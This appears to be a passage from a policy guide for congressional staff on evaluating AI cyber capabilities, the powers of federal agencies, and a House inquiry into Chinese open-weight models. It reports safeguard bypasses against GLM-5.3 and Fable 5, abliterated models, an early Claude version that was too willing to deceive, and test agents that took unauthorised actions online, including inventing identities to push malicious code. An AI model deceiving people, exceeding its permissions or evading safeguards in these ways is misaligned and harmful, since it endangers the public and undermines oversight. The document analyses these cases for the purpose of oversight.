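To say how far behind a model is, CAISI uses a statistical method from school testing, item response theory. It assigns each AI model a level of ability, θ, and each task a level of difficulty, δ. On the scale of CAISI's charts, the probability that a model solves a task is:

p = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(θ − δ)/400))

When a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, the model has a 50 percent chance of success. A model 400 points higher has ten times the odds, or about a 91 percent chance. CAISI estimates ability and difficulty from the results of many models on many tasks. The overall chart in the GLM-5.2 report uses 35 models and 15 benchmarks. Staff can then find the American model with a similar ability level and count the months between the two models' releases.

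By this method, GLM-5.2 matched the overall ability of GPT-5.2, a model six months older, and the cyber ability of Opus 4.6, a model four months older. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) separately estimated that GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. The institute had measured a gap of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. UK AISI's finding that the cyber gap had narrowed and CAISI's finding that the overall gap had widened can both be right, because they measure different abilities.

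The method reduces many abilities to one number. A model that is excellent at mathematics and poor at hacking could have the same overall level as one with the opposite strengths, though a committee would worry about them for different reasons.

### Kimi K3 and the simulated company network

Moonshot AI made Kimi K3 available on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI released the results of a joint preliminary test on 23 July, so Congress could read them before the planned publication. This timing is unusual, and it was valuable because Moonshot could still have changed its plans.

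The two institutes describe their two main tests in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). On ExploitBench, K3 scored 32 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent. K3 did not achieve the most serious result, running arbitrary code on the target, in any of 41 tasks. The most capable models did so in 20 on average.

The second test used "The Last Ones", a simulated company network with about 20 computers. An attacker has to complete 32 steps in order, which would take a human expert around 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the most capable American models averaged 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of 10 attempts.

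The institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own if someone directed it and gave it initial access. They acknowledged that nobody was defending the test network, that the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, and that the designers had made sure a route to the target existed. Their estimate of K3's overall cyber ability was less certain than the estimates for other models because it came from ExploitBench alone.

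### NIST's finding on GLM-5.3

On 14 August 2026 Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and warned that the model was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws. The company delayed releasing the model's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

The main finding of CAISI's 17 September assessment was that GLM-5.3 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model released so far. Anthropic cited this finding twelve days later when it published its own tests in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Using simple techniques, Anthropic got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic also acknowledged that GLM-5.3's abilities could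 help defenders.

Anthropic's researchers found that GLM-5.3 produced 50 complete exploits in 410 attempts on ExploitBench and Mythos Preview produced 56, as Kumari (2026) reported in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. Those rates, about 12 and 14 percent, are close enough to call the two models similar on this test, but they don't show that GLM-5.3 matches Mythos Preview at everything.

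The chairmen of the two House committees combined the findings in the foreword to their report. They attributed the comparison with Mythos Preview to "an American frontier AI developer" and correctly repeated NIST's ranking. Because they didn't name Anthropic, someone who read only the foreword wouldn't know that the comparison came from a competitor that keeps its own models' weights private. The chairmen also wrote that it was no longer safe to assume Chinese models were six months behind in areas such as cybersecurity. Anthropic's test supports this for exploit building, since Mythos Preview was between four and five months old when Z.ai released GLM-5.3. NIST's ranking doesn't support it, because the best open-weight model could still be far behind the best closed one.

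Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, tested GLM-5.3 on 13 realistic attack scenarios. The model refused none and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. In a separate test, Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked the model to find them. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that code memorized in training contributed to roughly 80 percent of the successful runs the reviewers examined. A model that has memorized the original program can detect a change without identifying why it is dangerous. Irregular had also seen closed models use memorized code this way.

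### Three runs in ten, then six

In April 2026, UK AISI tested Mythos Preview on tasks including a simulated attack called "The Last Ones". UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a significant improvement over earlier models on simulated attacks. Smith's *Claude Mythos Scores 73% on Expert CTF, Completes Full 32-Step Network Attack* reports that the model finished "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 runs. In May, the institute reported that a later version had finished it in 6 of 10, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

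Testers can't conclude from 10 runs that the model became twice as good in a month, because so few runs give only a rough idea of its true success rate. That rate is the share of runs the model would finish if testers could repeat the test thousands of times. Statisticians express this uncertainty with a 95% confidence interval. If they calculated one for each of many experiments, at least 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

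| Version of Mythos Preview | Runs finished | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 3 of 10 | 30% | About 7–65% |
| Later | 6 of 10 | 60% | About 26–88% |

These intervals use the exact binomial method. For the earlier version, it works like this:

1. Find the lowest plausible rate. With a true rate of 6.7 percent, the model would finish three or more runs out of 10 only 2.5 percent of the time.
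2. Find the highest plausible rate. With a true rate of 65.2 percent, it would finish three or fewer only 2.5 percent of the time.
3. Report everything between those two rates.

The intervals overlap from 26 to 65 percent, so both versions could have the same true rate. Overlap alone doesn't show whether they do, so a direct comparison is better. Together, the two versions finished nine of their 20 runs. If they were equally good, chance would still split those nine successes six to three or more unevenly about 37 percent of the time (Fisher's exact test, two-sided). Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant only if that figure is below 5 percent.

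This doesn't prove that the versions are equally good either. The later version also finished "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on industrial controls that no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts, which makes improvement the more likely explanation. More runs would also help distinguish improvement from chance. If each version had 30 runs and the success rates stayed the same, with 9 successes against 18, chance would produce such an uneven split only about 4 percent of the time.

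Small changes in results call for even more caution. Digital Today reported that GPT-5.5 finished "The Last Ones" in 2 of 10 runs in UK AISI's first assessment, while the institute's May figure was 3 of 10. One extra success is too little to support an argument. The average number of steps completed can be more informative, because a run that fails at step 30 counts for more than one that fails at step 3.

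### The September 2026 advisory

In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, their advisory of September 2026, the National Security Agency, CISA and the FBI list the American models that several of the six accused companies used and the abilities those companies wanted. For example, the agencies say Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, and that MiniMax tried to trick Anthropic's Claude Code into believing it was a MiniMax product.

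They also describe how the Chinese companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk, shared them among developers and used a grey market of resellers, known as "transfer stations", to hide where requests came from. When one route stopped working, the companies' systems automatically switched to another.

Two of the advisory's conclusions go beyond counting requests. The agencies say the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns, which is an intelligence judgment. They also infer from the scale and sophistication of the activity that distillation is the core of these companies' strategy. But volume alone doesn't show how much the copied answers helped. In a classified briefing, members could ask what share of each model's training data came from American models and how the agencies know.

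Some of the dates also need explaining. The agencies say that DeepSeek used several American models, including GPT-5, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But GPT-5 came out in August 2025, months after R1. DeepSeek released updated versions of both models, so the agencies may have worded the claim loosely, or they may have made a mistake. The schedule for Kimi K3 is tight, because Fable 5 was unavailable to everyone for part of June 2026 and K3 came out on 16 July. Staff should ask when Moonshot collected the data.

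The advisory was mainly a guide for companies trying to stop the activity. Warning signs include accounts that run around the clock and new subscriptions that immediately reach their limits. The agencies suggest that developers send suspected distillers to a weaker model without telling them, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). This could distort independent evaluations, because an evaluator may also send thousands of automated requests at all hours, and a developer could mistake it for a distiller and quietly give it worse answers. Evaluators should agree with the developer beforehand that their accounts will get the normal model.

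### The April 2026 demonstration

In April 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and NCITE, a counterterrorism research centre linked to the Department of Homeland Security, held a closed-door demonstration for members of both parties. Members could question ordinary and abliterated models, but the organisers concealed the models' names, according to AI Law Wiki's *News House Jailbroken AI Demo Federal Framework 2026* (2026). The researchers showed how the abliterated models would help with requests about weapons, terrorism and cyberattacks. Republican Representative August Pfluger called it "very scary", and Andy Ogles, also a Republican, was struck by how much of the technology was "readily off the shelf".

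The demonstration showed members that people can remove a model's refusals and that the modified model is easy to use. It couldn't show them whether the answers were correct, since few members are qualified to judge instructions for making a weapon. It also didn't measure marginal risk, which depends on what someone could find without the model. In a useful follow-up, specialists would grade the model's answers and ordinary search results for accuracy and usefulness, without knowing which were which.

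People described the models as "jailbroken", though the researchers had used abliterated ones. The difference matters when members write a bill, because a rule requiring companies to fix jailbreaks could improve a hosted service but would do nothing about altered copies that people run themselves.

### The OpenAI and Anthropic briefings

OpenAI and Anthropic gave separate classified briefings to the committee's staff that same week. They discussed their new cyber-capable models, the danger to critical infrastructure and the White House memo on distillation, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*. Anthropic was withholding Mythos Preview from general release, and OpenAI was releasing GPT-5.4-Cyber in stages. OpenAI also briefed other House and Senate committees.

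Separate sessions let staff ask both companies the same questions and compare the answers. But both companies had an interest in how Congress saw their models and their Chinese competitors. The public learned little more than the list of topics.

Andrew Garbarino, the committee's chair, said such meetings help ensure that "Congress is asking the right questions", and they are well suited to that. If a committee wants to use a claim from a classified briefing in a public report, it should ask for an unclassified version and have CAISI or another agency check the claim.

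### What to ask of any result

- Which version did you test, and how? CAISI ran a compressed version of GLM-5.2 because Z.ai appeared to offer that version to its own users. It then reproduced some of Z.ai's published scores to check that compression hadn't weakened the model. Staff should also ask how many attempts the model got and how much computing it could use.
- Which safeguards were on? A test with safeguards off measures what a model can do. It doesn't show what an ordinary customer can get from it, and a test of a hosted service doesn't show what someone can do with downloaded weights.
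- What did you compare it with, and how did you score it? Mythos Preview scored 57 percent on ExploitBench in CAISI's July report and about 14 percent in Anthropic's September tests. CAISI gave credit for intermediate steps, while Anthropic's figure counted complete exploits. Even the two government reports from July give GLM-5.2 different scores on this benchmark, 21.4 and 24 percent, so it is safer to compare models within one report.
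- Who paid for the test, and who gains from the result? Anthropic tested a competitor's model, and CAISI belongs to a department whose secretary promotes American AI. Neither fact makes the results wrong, but an evaluator with different interests should repeat the most important ones.
- What did you withhold, and why? A tester may have good reason to keep attack code or unfixed flaws secret, but not the number of failed runs. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, tested 15 Chinese models in 2025 and found high security risks, but it anonymised most of the results, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. A committee can't use such a result to judge a particular model unless the institute reveals which one it tested.

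## Telling research bodies from agencies with authority

Research bodies such as CAISI measure AI systems or pay others to study them, but nobody is required to act on their findings. In September 2026, CAISI reported that GLM-5.3 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far, but CAISI couldn't have stopped Z.ai from publishing the weights or an American company from downloading them. Agencies with authority can order someone to act, forbid an activity or punish a violation, but only within the field that Congress gave them.

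A quick way to tell them apart is by what happens to a company that ignores them. A developer can ignore CAISI's advice without breaking the law, but it can face criminal charges if it wilfully ignores a licence requirement from BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control office.

### What each federal body may do

| Body | Legal basis | Access to unreleased models | Powers | Main committees (House; Senate) |
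|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST and CAISI | The NIST Act; the Commerce Secretary set CAISI's mandate in 2025 | By agreement with the developer | Tests, guidelines and voluntary standards | Science; Commerce |
| National Science Foundation | National Science Foundation Act of 1950 | Only through researchers it funds | Awards grants, sets their conditions and can end them | Science; Commerce, and Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions |
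| Energy Department laboratories | Atomic Energy Act of 1954 and Department of Energy Organization Act of 1977 | By agreement; some can use nuclear secrets in tests | Research and classified testing, but no regulation of AI | Science, Energy and Commerce, and Armed Services; Energy and Natural Resources, and Armed Services |
| CISA | Homeland Security Act of 2002, amended in 2018 | By agreement | Orders to civilian federal agencies, and mostly advice to everyone else | Homeland Security; Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs |
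| National Security Agency (NSA) | National Security Act of 1947 and presidential orders | By agreement or as a customer | Gathers foreign intelligence and protects national security systems | Intelligence and Armed Services in both chambers |
| BIS | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | None routinely, but it can demand exporters' records | Requires licences and penalises violations | Foreign Affairs; Banking |
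| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Federal Trade Commission Act of 1914 | None routinely, but it can compel documents and answers | Investigates and sues over deceptive or unfair practices | Energy and Commerce, and Judiciary; Commerce, and Judiciary |

Any of these bodies can download an open-weight model and test it without asking.

CAISI replaced the U.S. AI Safety Institute in June 2025. The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* criticizes "censorship and regulations" in the name of national security, but neither the old institute nor CAISI has had the power to regulate. CAISI's job is to make voluntary agreements with developers, lead unclassified tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and look for backdoors in foreign models.

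The centre's name has changed again. On 29 September 2026, President Trump told agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" where the law allows, according to Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move*. By late November, NIST's website called the centre the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* and listed almost the same mandate. Staff who request documents should use both names.

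CISA gives both orders and advice, sometimes about the same thing. It keeps a catalogue of software flaws that attackers are known to exploit. In 2021 it ordered civilian federal agencies to fix the listed flaws by set dates, but for a private water company the list is only advice. A 2022 law also directs CISA to write rules requiring infrastructure operators to report serious attacks.

The FTC can sue a developer that lies about its safeguards. It might also treat very weak security as an unfair practice, as it has with companies that exposed customers' data. But it usually acts after something has gone wrong, and it doesn't approve models before release.

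Research can have consequences when another agency uses it to make a decision. NIST has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, to support tests of AI during procurement. CAISI supplies the results, and the buyers decide whether to sign a contract.

### METR and Apollo Research

METR, an American nonprofit, measures how long and complex a task an AI agent can finish on its own. Apollo Research, founded in London, tests whether models deceive the people who use or train them. Neither has legal authority. They can test a public model like any other customer, but need the developer's permission to examine an unreleased model or one with its safeguards off.

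The developer decides how much time outside evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research get and which records they see. In April 2025, METR said it had tested OpenAI's o3 model in a relatively short time before release. The following month, Anthropic disclosed in its system card for Claude Opus 4 that Apollo had advised against releasing an early version because it was too willing to deceive. Anthropic said it had largely fixed the problem before releasing a later version. Apollo's advice apparently helped, but Apollo could not have blocked the release if Anthropic had disagreed.

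A committee should ask evaluators what their agreements let them publish, and whether they may report an urgent danger to the government. A confidentiality agreement doesn't excuse an evaluator from a congressional subpoena. An evaluator that volunteers information could lose access to the next model, so it may welcome a subpoena.

### From Amazon's report to the shutdown of Fable 5

One finding went through most of this system in June 2026. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to vetted partners. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws despite its safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

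The government learned of the report, and on 12 June the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using either model. Fortune (2026) reported that the ban covered even Anthropic's non-citizen employees. The ban led Anthropic to switch both models off for everyone.

Anthropic disputed the danger. It said every other model it tried, including its own older Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could write the same exploit code. If so, the added risk was small. But Anthropic had a commercial interest in that conclusion, and the government published neither its order nor its reasons, so outsiders couldn't compare the two accounts.

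Amazon and Anthropic could have published technical findings, subject to any agreement between them, and so could CAISI, which can publish unclassified evaluations. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested its safeguards before and after the repair and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". A committee should get CAISI's own test report, because Anthropic is summarising a test of its own product.

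CISA could warn power and water companies, alone or with the NSA and FBI. It could also pass on advice about fixing the flaws, but it couldn't make a private water company install a patch. Some operators answer to regulators with more authority, such as the federal energy regulators who enforce cybersecurity standards for the main electricity grid.

Commerce could restrict the model because the department controls exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies the 2018 export-control law as the most likely basis. That law lets the department privately notify a company that it needs a licence for an activity that may involve weapons of mass destruction. Commerce had often sent chip exporters letters of this kind about particular customers, but never one this broad. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the directive the first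 known use of export controls of this kind.

The restriction also took Mythos away from the government's own defenders at the NSA, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026). On 26 June Commerce let about 100 organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that it said blocked Amazon's method more than 99 percent of the time, though the filter also blocked more harmless programming requests.

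According to Paubox, Lutnick wrote that his department and Anthropic had worked to "analyze and approve Fable 5". The word "approve" suggests a licensing system, which President Trump had declined to create earlier that month. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at Commerce under George W. Bush, welcomed the outcome but said the episode showed the risks of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking".

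Export controls also left a large gap because they applied only to foreigners. Americans lost Fable 5 because Anthropic couldn't check everyone's nationality. With a reliable check, the company could have kept serving Americans, including criminals. No federal agency has a general power to make a developer withdraw a model from Americans because it is dangerous.

The gap would have been wider if Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights. Export rules generally don't cover software that is already public, and no order could have recalled the copies. CISA could still have issued warnings, and prosecutors could have charged people who used the model to break into computers.

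### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, a week before Anthropic released Fable 5. The official text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs agencies to design a voluntary process:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building is a "covered frontier model".
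2. The NSA's director decides, using a classified test of the model's hacking abilities and consulting other officials.
3. The developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The public may have to wait longer than 30 days, because the partners get the model first. A draft from May would have given the government 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

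The order expressly rules out using this process to create mandatory licences. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers face no penalty for staying out but may find it harder to win government contracts. Participants may learn little about their own results, because agencies will share assessments only "as appropriate". The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) adds that participants will have limited means to challenge the NSA's decision.

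Other parts of the order use agencies' existing powers. CISA had 30 days to issue binding directives on protecting civilian federal systems, and the Attorney General must prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to hack computers. The Treasury had 30 days to form a voluntary clearinghouse where companies and agencies find software flaws and coordinate repairs.

The order doesn't mention CAISI. The Commerce Department, through NIST's director, only advises on the design of the tests, and the NSA makes the main decision. The House Science Committee may struggle to oversee the most important federal tests of AI, because the NSA answers mainly to the intelligence and armed services committees.

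Officials showed companies the resulting framework on 4 August. Under it, developers would keep their models in high-security environments and log everyone who used them, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The framework did not clearly define "state-of-the-art" abilities or a national security risk, though both determine which models it covers. Later that month, the White House was still deciding what NIST and CISA would do, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

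Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected to the White House keeping the framework private. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, also quotes Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favours new technology, who saw possible reasons to classify the tests but none to hide how the programme works. Defenders of the secrecy cited national security and said the framework was still changing. A committee could accept both arguments for keeping the tests secret and still ask for the rules on who sees a company's model and how a developer can appeal.

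### The exclusion of open-weight models

The executive order doesn't mention open weights, but Axios reported that the unpublished framework covers only closed models and includes a statement that nothing in it restricts open models after release. Officials told companies that the framework might include open models later, according to Mitchell.

Press accounts of the August meetings don't give an official reason for leaving out Kimi K3 and American open-weight models. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, who said the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese models. The framework depends on developers' cooperation, which Chinese companies are less likely to give. That is a good explanation for omitting Kimi K3, but not for omitting the American models.

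The administration also wants American open models to spread. On the day of the meetings, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said he hoped American models would become the world's preferred choice, according to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide*. He argued that regulation would strangle innovation and be "obsolete 48 hours" after it was finished. The administration has also said that open models offer benefits such as lower costs and better privacy. These are reasons to publish models, which a voluntary test would not prevent.

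Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that staff from Nvidia, a major American developer of open models, attended the framework meetings. Nvidia's chief executive at the time, Jensen Huang, had met Trump and Lutnick the week before. The meetings gave Nvidia a chance to influence the policy, but they don't show that it asked for the exclusion. A committee could request the written comments that companies sent the White House.

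A better argument for the exclusion is that universities and small companies may lack the secure facilities and cleared staff that classified testing requires. The government can also test open models itself once the weights are public. But testing before publication matters more for open models than for closed ones, because the developer can't withdraw an open model after publishing it. Testing before publication is also practical, as the joint British and American test of Kimi K3 showed.

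### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Other members include FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon technology chief Emil Michael and federal personnel director Scott Kupor, according to AP's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal* (2026). AP's list includes nobody from the Commerce Department, which runs both CAISI and BIS.

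The task force coordinates agencies and consults companies and the public. It isn't a regulator. Ferguson's commission can sue a developer, for example, but his seat on the task force doesn't give the task force that power. According to Eastern Eye, the task force should report within 120 days on AI's risks and opportunities and the government's role. If the 120 days began with the announcement, the report is due around 1 February 2027, when the new Democratic chairs will just be starting work.

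Presidents of both parties have resisted letting close White House advisers testify. Committees will probably learn more by asking each member what their own agency has done. They can ask Clayton what the intelligence agencies know about stolen model weights, and Ferguson whether the FTC is examining developers' safety claims.

### Should the people who test models also enforce the rules?

The main argument for keeping testing and enforcement apart is that developers will share more with people who can't punish them. A company may hand over an unreleased model, switch off its safeguards and describe its engineers' worries if none of this can lead to a fine.

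Aviation partly supports this argument. In 1976 NASA replaced the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) as the collector of confidential safety reports because pilots didn't trust the agency that could suspend their licences. Pilots and other aviation workers have since sent in well over a million reports. But the FAA kept its power to ground aircraft, and used it on the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019 after two crashes. Confidential reporting therefore worked alongside a strong regulator, and American AI has no such regulator.

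Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to federal testing in May 2026, though no law required it. They may have trusted CAISI because it couldn't punish them. They may also have hoped to avoid stricter rules, since the White House was taking more interest in safety.

The argument that enforcement scares developers away is harder to reconcile with Commerce's action against Fable 5. When Commerce lifted the controls, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its models and safeguards, staff to work with the testers, and computing power. OpenAI also initially limited its new GPT-5.6 models to selected partners at the government's request, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Pressure seems to have increased cooperation, at least for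 a while.

Amazon's researchers wrote a report about a business partner's product, and the government restricted that product within days. This might discourage researchers at other companies from putting similar findings in writing. There is no public evidence yet that this has happened, so committees should ask about it in private briefings.

Critics of separation say that findings change little when they carry no consequences. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, found in June that Commerce had published only three assessments of Chinese models, each weeks or months after finishing the analysis. CNAS's *Red Lines* (2026) called for risk assessments within 72 hours of a model's release, cybersecurity alerts from CISA and a classified testing programme at the Energy Department. CAISI has since become faster, finishing its report on GLM-5.2 in 22 days and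 its joint test of Kimi K3 in seven. By November, though, neither test had led to any publicly known new restriction on Z.ai or Moonshot. BIS had restricted American exports to Z.ai by adding it to the Entity List in January 2025, long before CAISI tested GLM-5.2.

The critics also object that a developer can withdraw access it gave voluntarily. Even without a dispute, that access can be limited, as when METR had only a short time with o3. A legal right to test models would fix this, but it would also make the testers part of an enforcement system. Some bills would create a regulator or move testing to another department.

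CAISI and BIS, the export-control office, are also less separate than they look. Both answer to the Commerce Secretary, and the Commerce Department said when it created CAISI that the two would regularly work together. A developer that shows CAISI a weakness therefore has to consider that BIS may hear about it. Committees should ask for the written rules on sharing test results between the two offices. On the evidence so far, there is a good case for giving testers and enforcers separate staff and records, but a weak case for having no enforcer.

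### Questions for the wrong agency

If a member of Congress asks CAISI's director why the centre let a company release a dangerous model, the director can truthfully answer that CAISI has no power to stop a release. By then the member has used much of a five-minute turn, and the Commerce Secretary, who could have considered export controls, isn't there to answer.

Members can also mistake advice for law. Congress told NIST to write its AI Risk Management Framework, a guide to finding and reducing the dangers of AI systems, but didn't require companies to follow it. A developer can ignore the guide without breaking a rule, but if it promised customers to follow it and didn't, the FTC might have a case for deception.

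| Question that goes wrong | Better question | Who should answer |
|---|---|---|
| Why did CAISI allow this release? | What did you find, and when did you tell the secretary? | CAISI |
| Why didn't CAISI restrict the model? | Did you consider requiring a licence, and why did you decide as you did? | Commerce Secretary or BIS |
| How many companies has CISA fined for ignoring its AI advice? | Which infrastructure operators got the warning, and how many fixed the flaw? | CISA |
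| Why did you violate NIST's framework? | Did you promise a customer or agency that you would follow it? | The developer |
| Why didn't METR stop the company? | What were you unable to test, and what couldn't you publish? | METR |

At the June hearing, Andy Ogles said his subcommittee would watch how CISA turned early access to models into "practical guidance and vulnerability remediation" for infrastructure operators, according to Hendrix. That task matched CISA's powers. To measure the agency's progress, members could ask at a future hearing how many flaws it had helped operators fix.

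Research bodies should still answer for their own conduct, including the safety of their tests. In August UK AISI disclosed that AI agents had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs, according to Nextgov. One agent invented online identities and pressed a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project. The volunteer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm. Members could ask CAISI and the NSA how they isolate their tests, who monitors the tests and whether they have had similar incidents.

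## An inquiry followed through: Chinese open-weight models in American companies

American companies may legally use Chinese AI models, though some government departments have banned them, CNBC noted in a July article excerpted by Slashdot. By then several well-known companies were using them openly, partly to save money. Two House committees spent almost seven months examining why companies were using these models. In a report of about 50 pages, published on 20 November 2026, they urged the government to keep Chinese models out of its own systems and help build American replacements. The committees collected good evidence of why companies choose these models and how hard it can be to give them up, but much less evidence that using them had harmed anyone.

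### Why the committees chose Airbnb and Anysphere

Two Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino of the Homeland Security Committee and John Moolenaar of the Select Committee on China, opened the inquiry on 29 April, six days after the White House memo on distillation. They had already joined other Republicans in December 2025 in urging the Pentagon to list DeepSeek as a Chinese military company, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026).

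They started with two companies whose use of Chinese models had already attracted attention. Airbnb had publicly said it relied on Alibaba's Qwen for customer service because the model was "fast and cheap". Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, had reportedly built its Composer 2 coding model on a model from Moonshot AI, a company that American developers accuse of distilling their models.

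Anysphere was probably the more important choice, because programmers put code that Cursor generates into products that many other people use, while a bad answer from Airbnb's support system affects one customer.

The chairmen asked both chief executives how their companies used Chinese models, why they chose them and what they discussed with the models' developers, according to Jones (2026), in *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*. They also asked for in-person briefings from employees involved in the decisions. IANS's *US probes firms using Chinese AI, citing data exposure, censorship risks* adds that the chairmen requested details of data handling and security assessments, with replies due in May.

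These requests were useful, especially the one for security assessments, which could show what the companies had checked before Congress took an interest. But the chairmen also told Airbnb that American companies adopting these models were "importing an architecture designed to serve the Chinese state". The inquiry needed to test this claim, among others, and the committees had not yet received any evidence from Airbnb.

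### DoorDash joins the inquiry in July

Andy Fang, technology chief of the food delivery company DoorDash, said in July that a Moonshot model offered "better quality" at a "cheaper cost", Fortune reported. Moonshot published the weights of a more powerful model, Kimi K3, on 27 July. Four days later the chairmen wrote to DoorDash's chief executive, Tony Xu.

The new letter was more balanced than the one to Airbnb. The chairmen acknowledged that companies might choose Chinese models for their abilities, lower cost and greater customization, according to the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI* (2026). The committee was less restrained in its press release, where it called DoorDash's choice "A Recipe for Risk".

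All three companies briefed the committees and supplied documents or written answers. Committee members and staff also reviewed internal evaluations, received classified briefings and held private roundtables with federal agencies, industry representatives and academics. They consulted frontier AI developers too, some of which compete with Chinese developers, but the chairmen don't name them in the report's foreword.

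The report has a classified annex, which outsiders can't check. Its two public annexes cover state support for Chinese AI developers and links between Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) and the Chinese military's Cyberspace Force.

### What the three companies reported

| Company | Chinese models | Main use described | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airbnb | Alibaba's Qwen | Customer support | It used American hosting and valued the freedom to customize the models |
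| Anysphere | Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 | Base for Composer 2, its flagship coding model | It planned to explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models |
| DoorDash | Several model families | Company operations | It had 25 approved model families and estimated that replacement would take six months |

All three said they chose models for performance, cost, flexibility and latency (how long a user waits for an answer). Airbnb told the committees that proprietary models offered "limited flexibility", while open-weight models offered "full flexibility". A company with the weights can retrain the model on its own customer conversations or code and keep using that version for as long as it likes.

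DoorDash described the most detailed safeguards. It treated the model's inputs, outputs and proposed actions as untrusted, so that its other systems would not automatically act on what the model produced. It accepted only secure file formats, because some formats can run hidden code when opened. It also used several overlapping guardrails and checked each file's cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint that changes if the file is altered.

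The hash check can show that DoorDash received the file Moonshot or Alibaba published, but not that the model was harmless. Limiting what the model may do offers some protection against a hidden defect, because other controls may still block a harmful suggestion.

The three cases are useful, but they don't show how typical American companies use Chinese models. The committees chose companies that had attracted attention, and none runs a power grid, hospital or bank. To support their recommendations on critical infrastructure, the committees could have asked a utility the same questions. They could also have questioned a similar company that had tested Chinese models and rejected them.

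### The usage and price figures

In their April letter to Anysphere, the chairmen wrote that Chinese models' share of "global AI workloads" had reportedly grown from one percent in late 2024 to 30 percent by the end of 2025. These figures closely match those in a study by Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, and OpenRouter, an American service that sends customers' requests to different AI models. The study found growth from 1.2 percent to nearly 30 percent, according to ARY News' *Chinese open-source AI models capture nearly 30% of global usage*.

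OpenRouter can count only the requests it handles, and most AI use goes elsewhere. Its customers also want to switch easily between models, so they may be unusually willing to try cheap new ones. The chairmen should have described the figure as a share of OpenRouter's traffic.

*America Needs Homegrown Open-Weight Models* (Uren 2026), a Lawfare article, reports that by August 2026 open-weight models received 60 percent of the tokens that Americans sent through OpenRouter, and that most of those models were Chinese. That figure doesn't measure Chinese models' share of all American AI use. The committees warned that spending data from such services could "drastically understate" the true use because it misses companies that run models on their own computers. They are right about that gap, but OpenRouter's customers are unusual, which could make the estimate too high.

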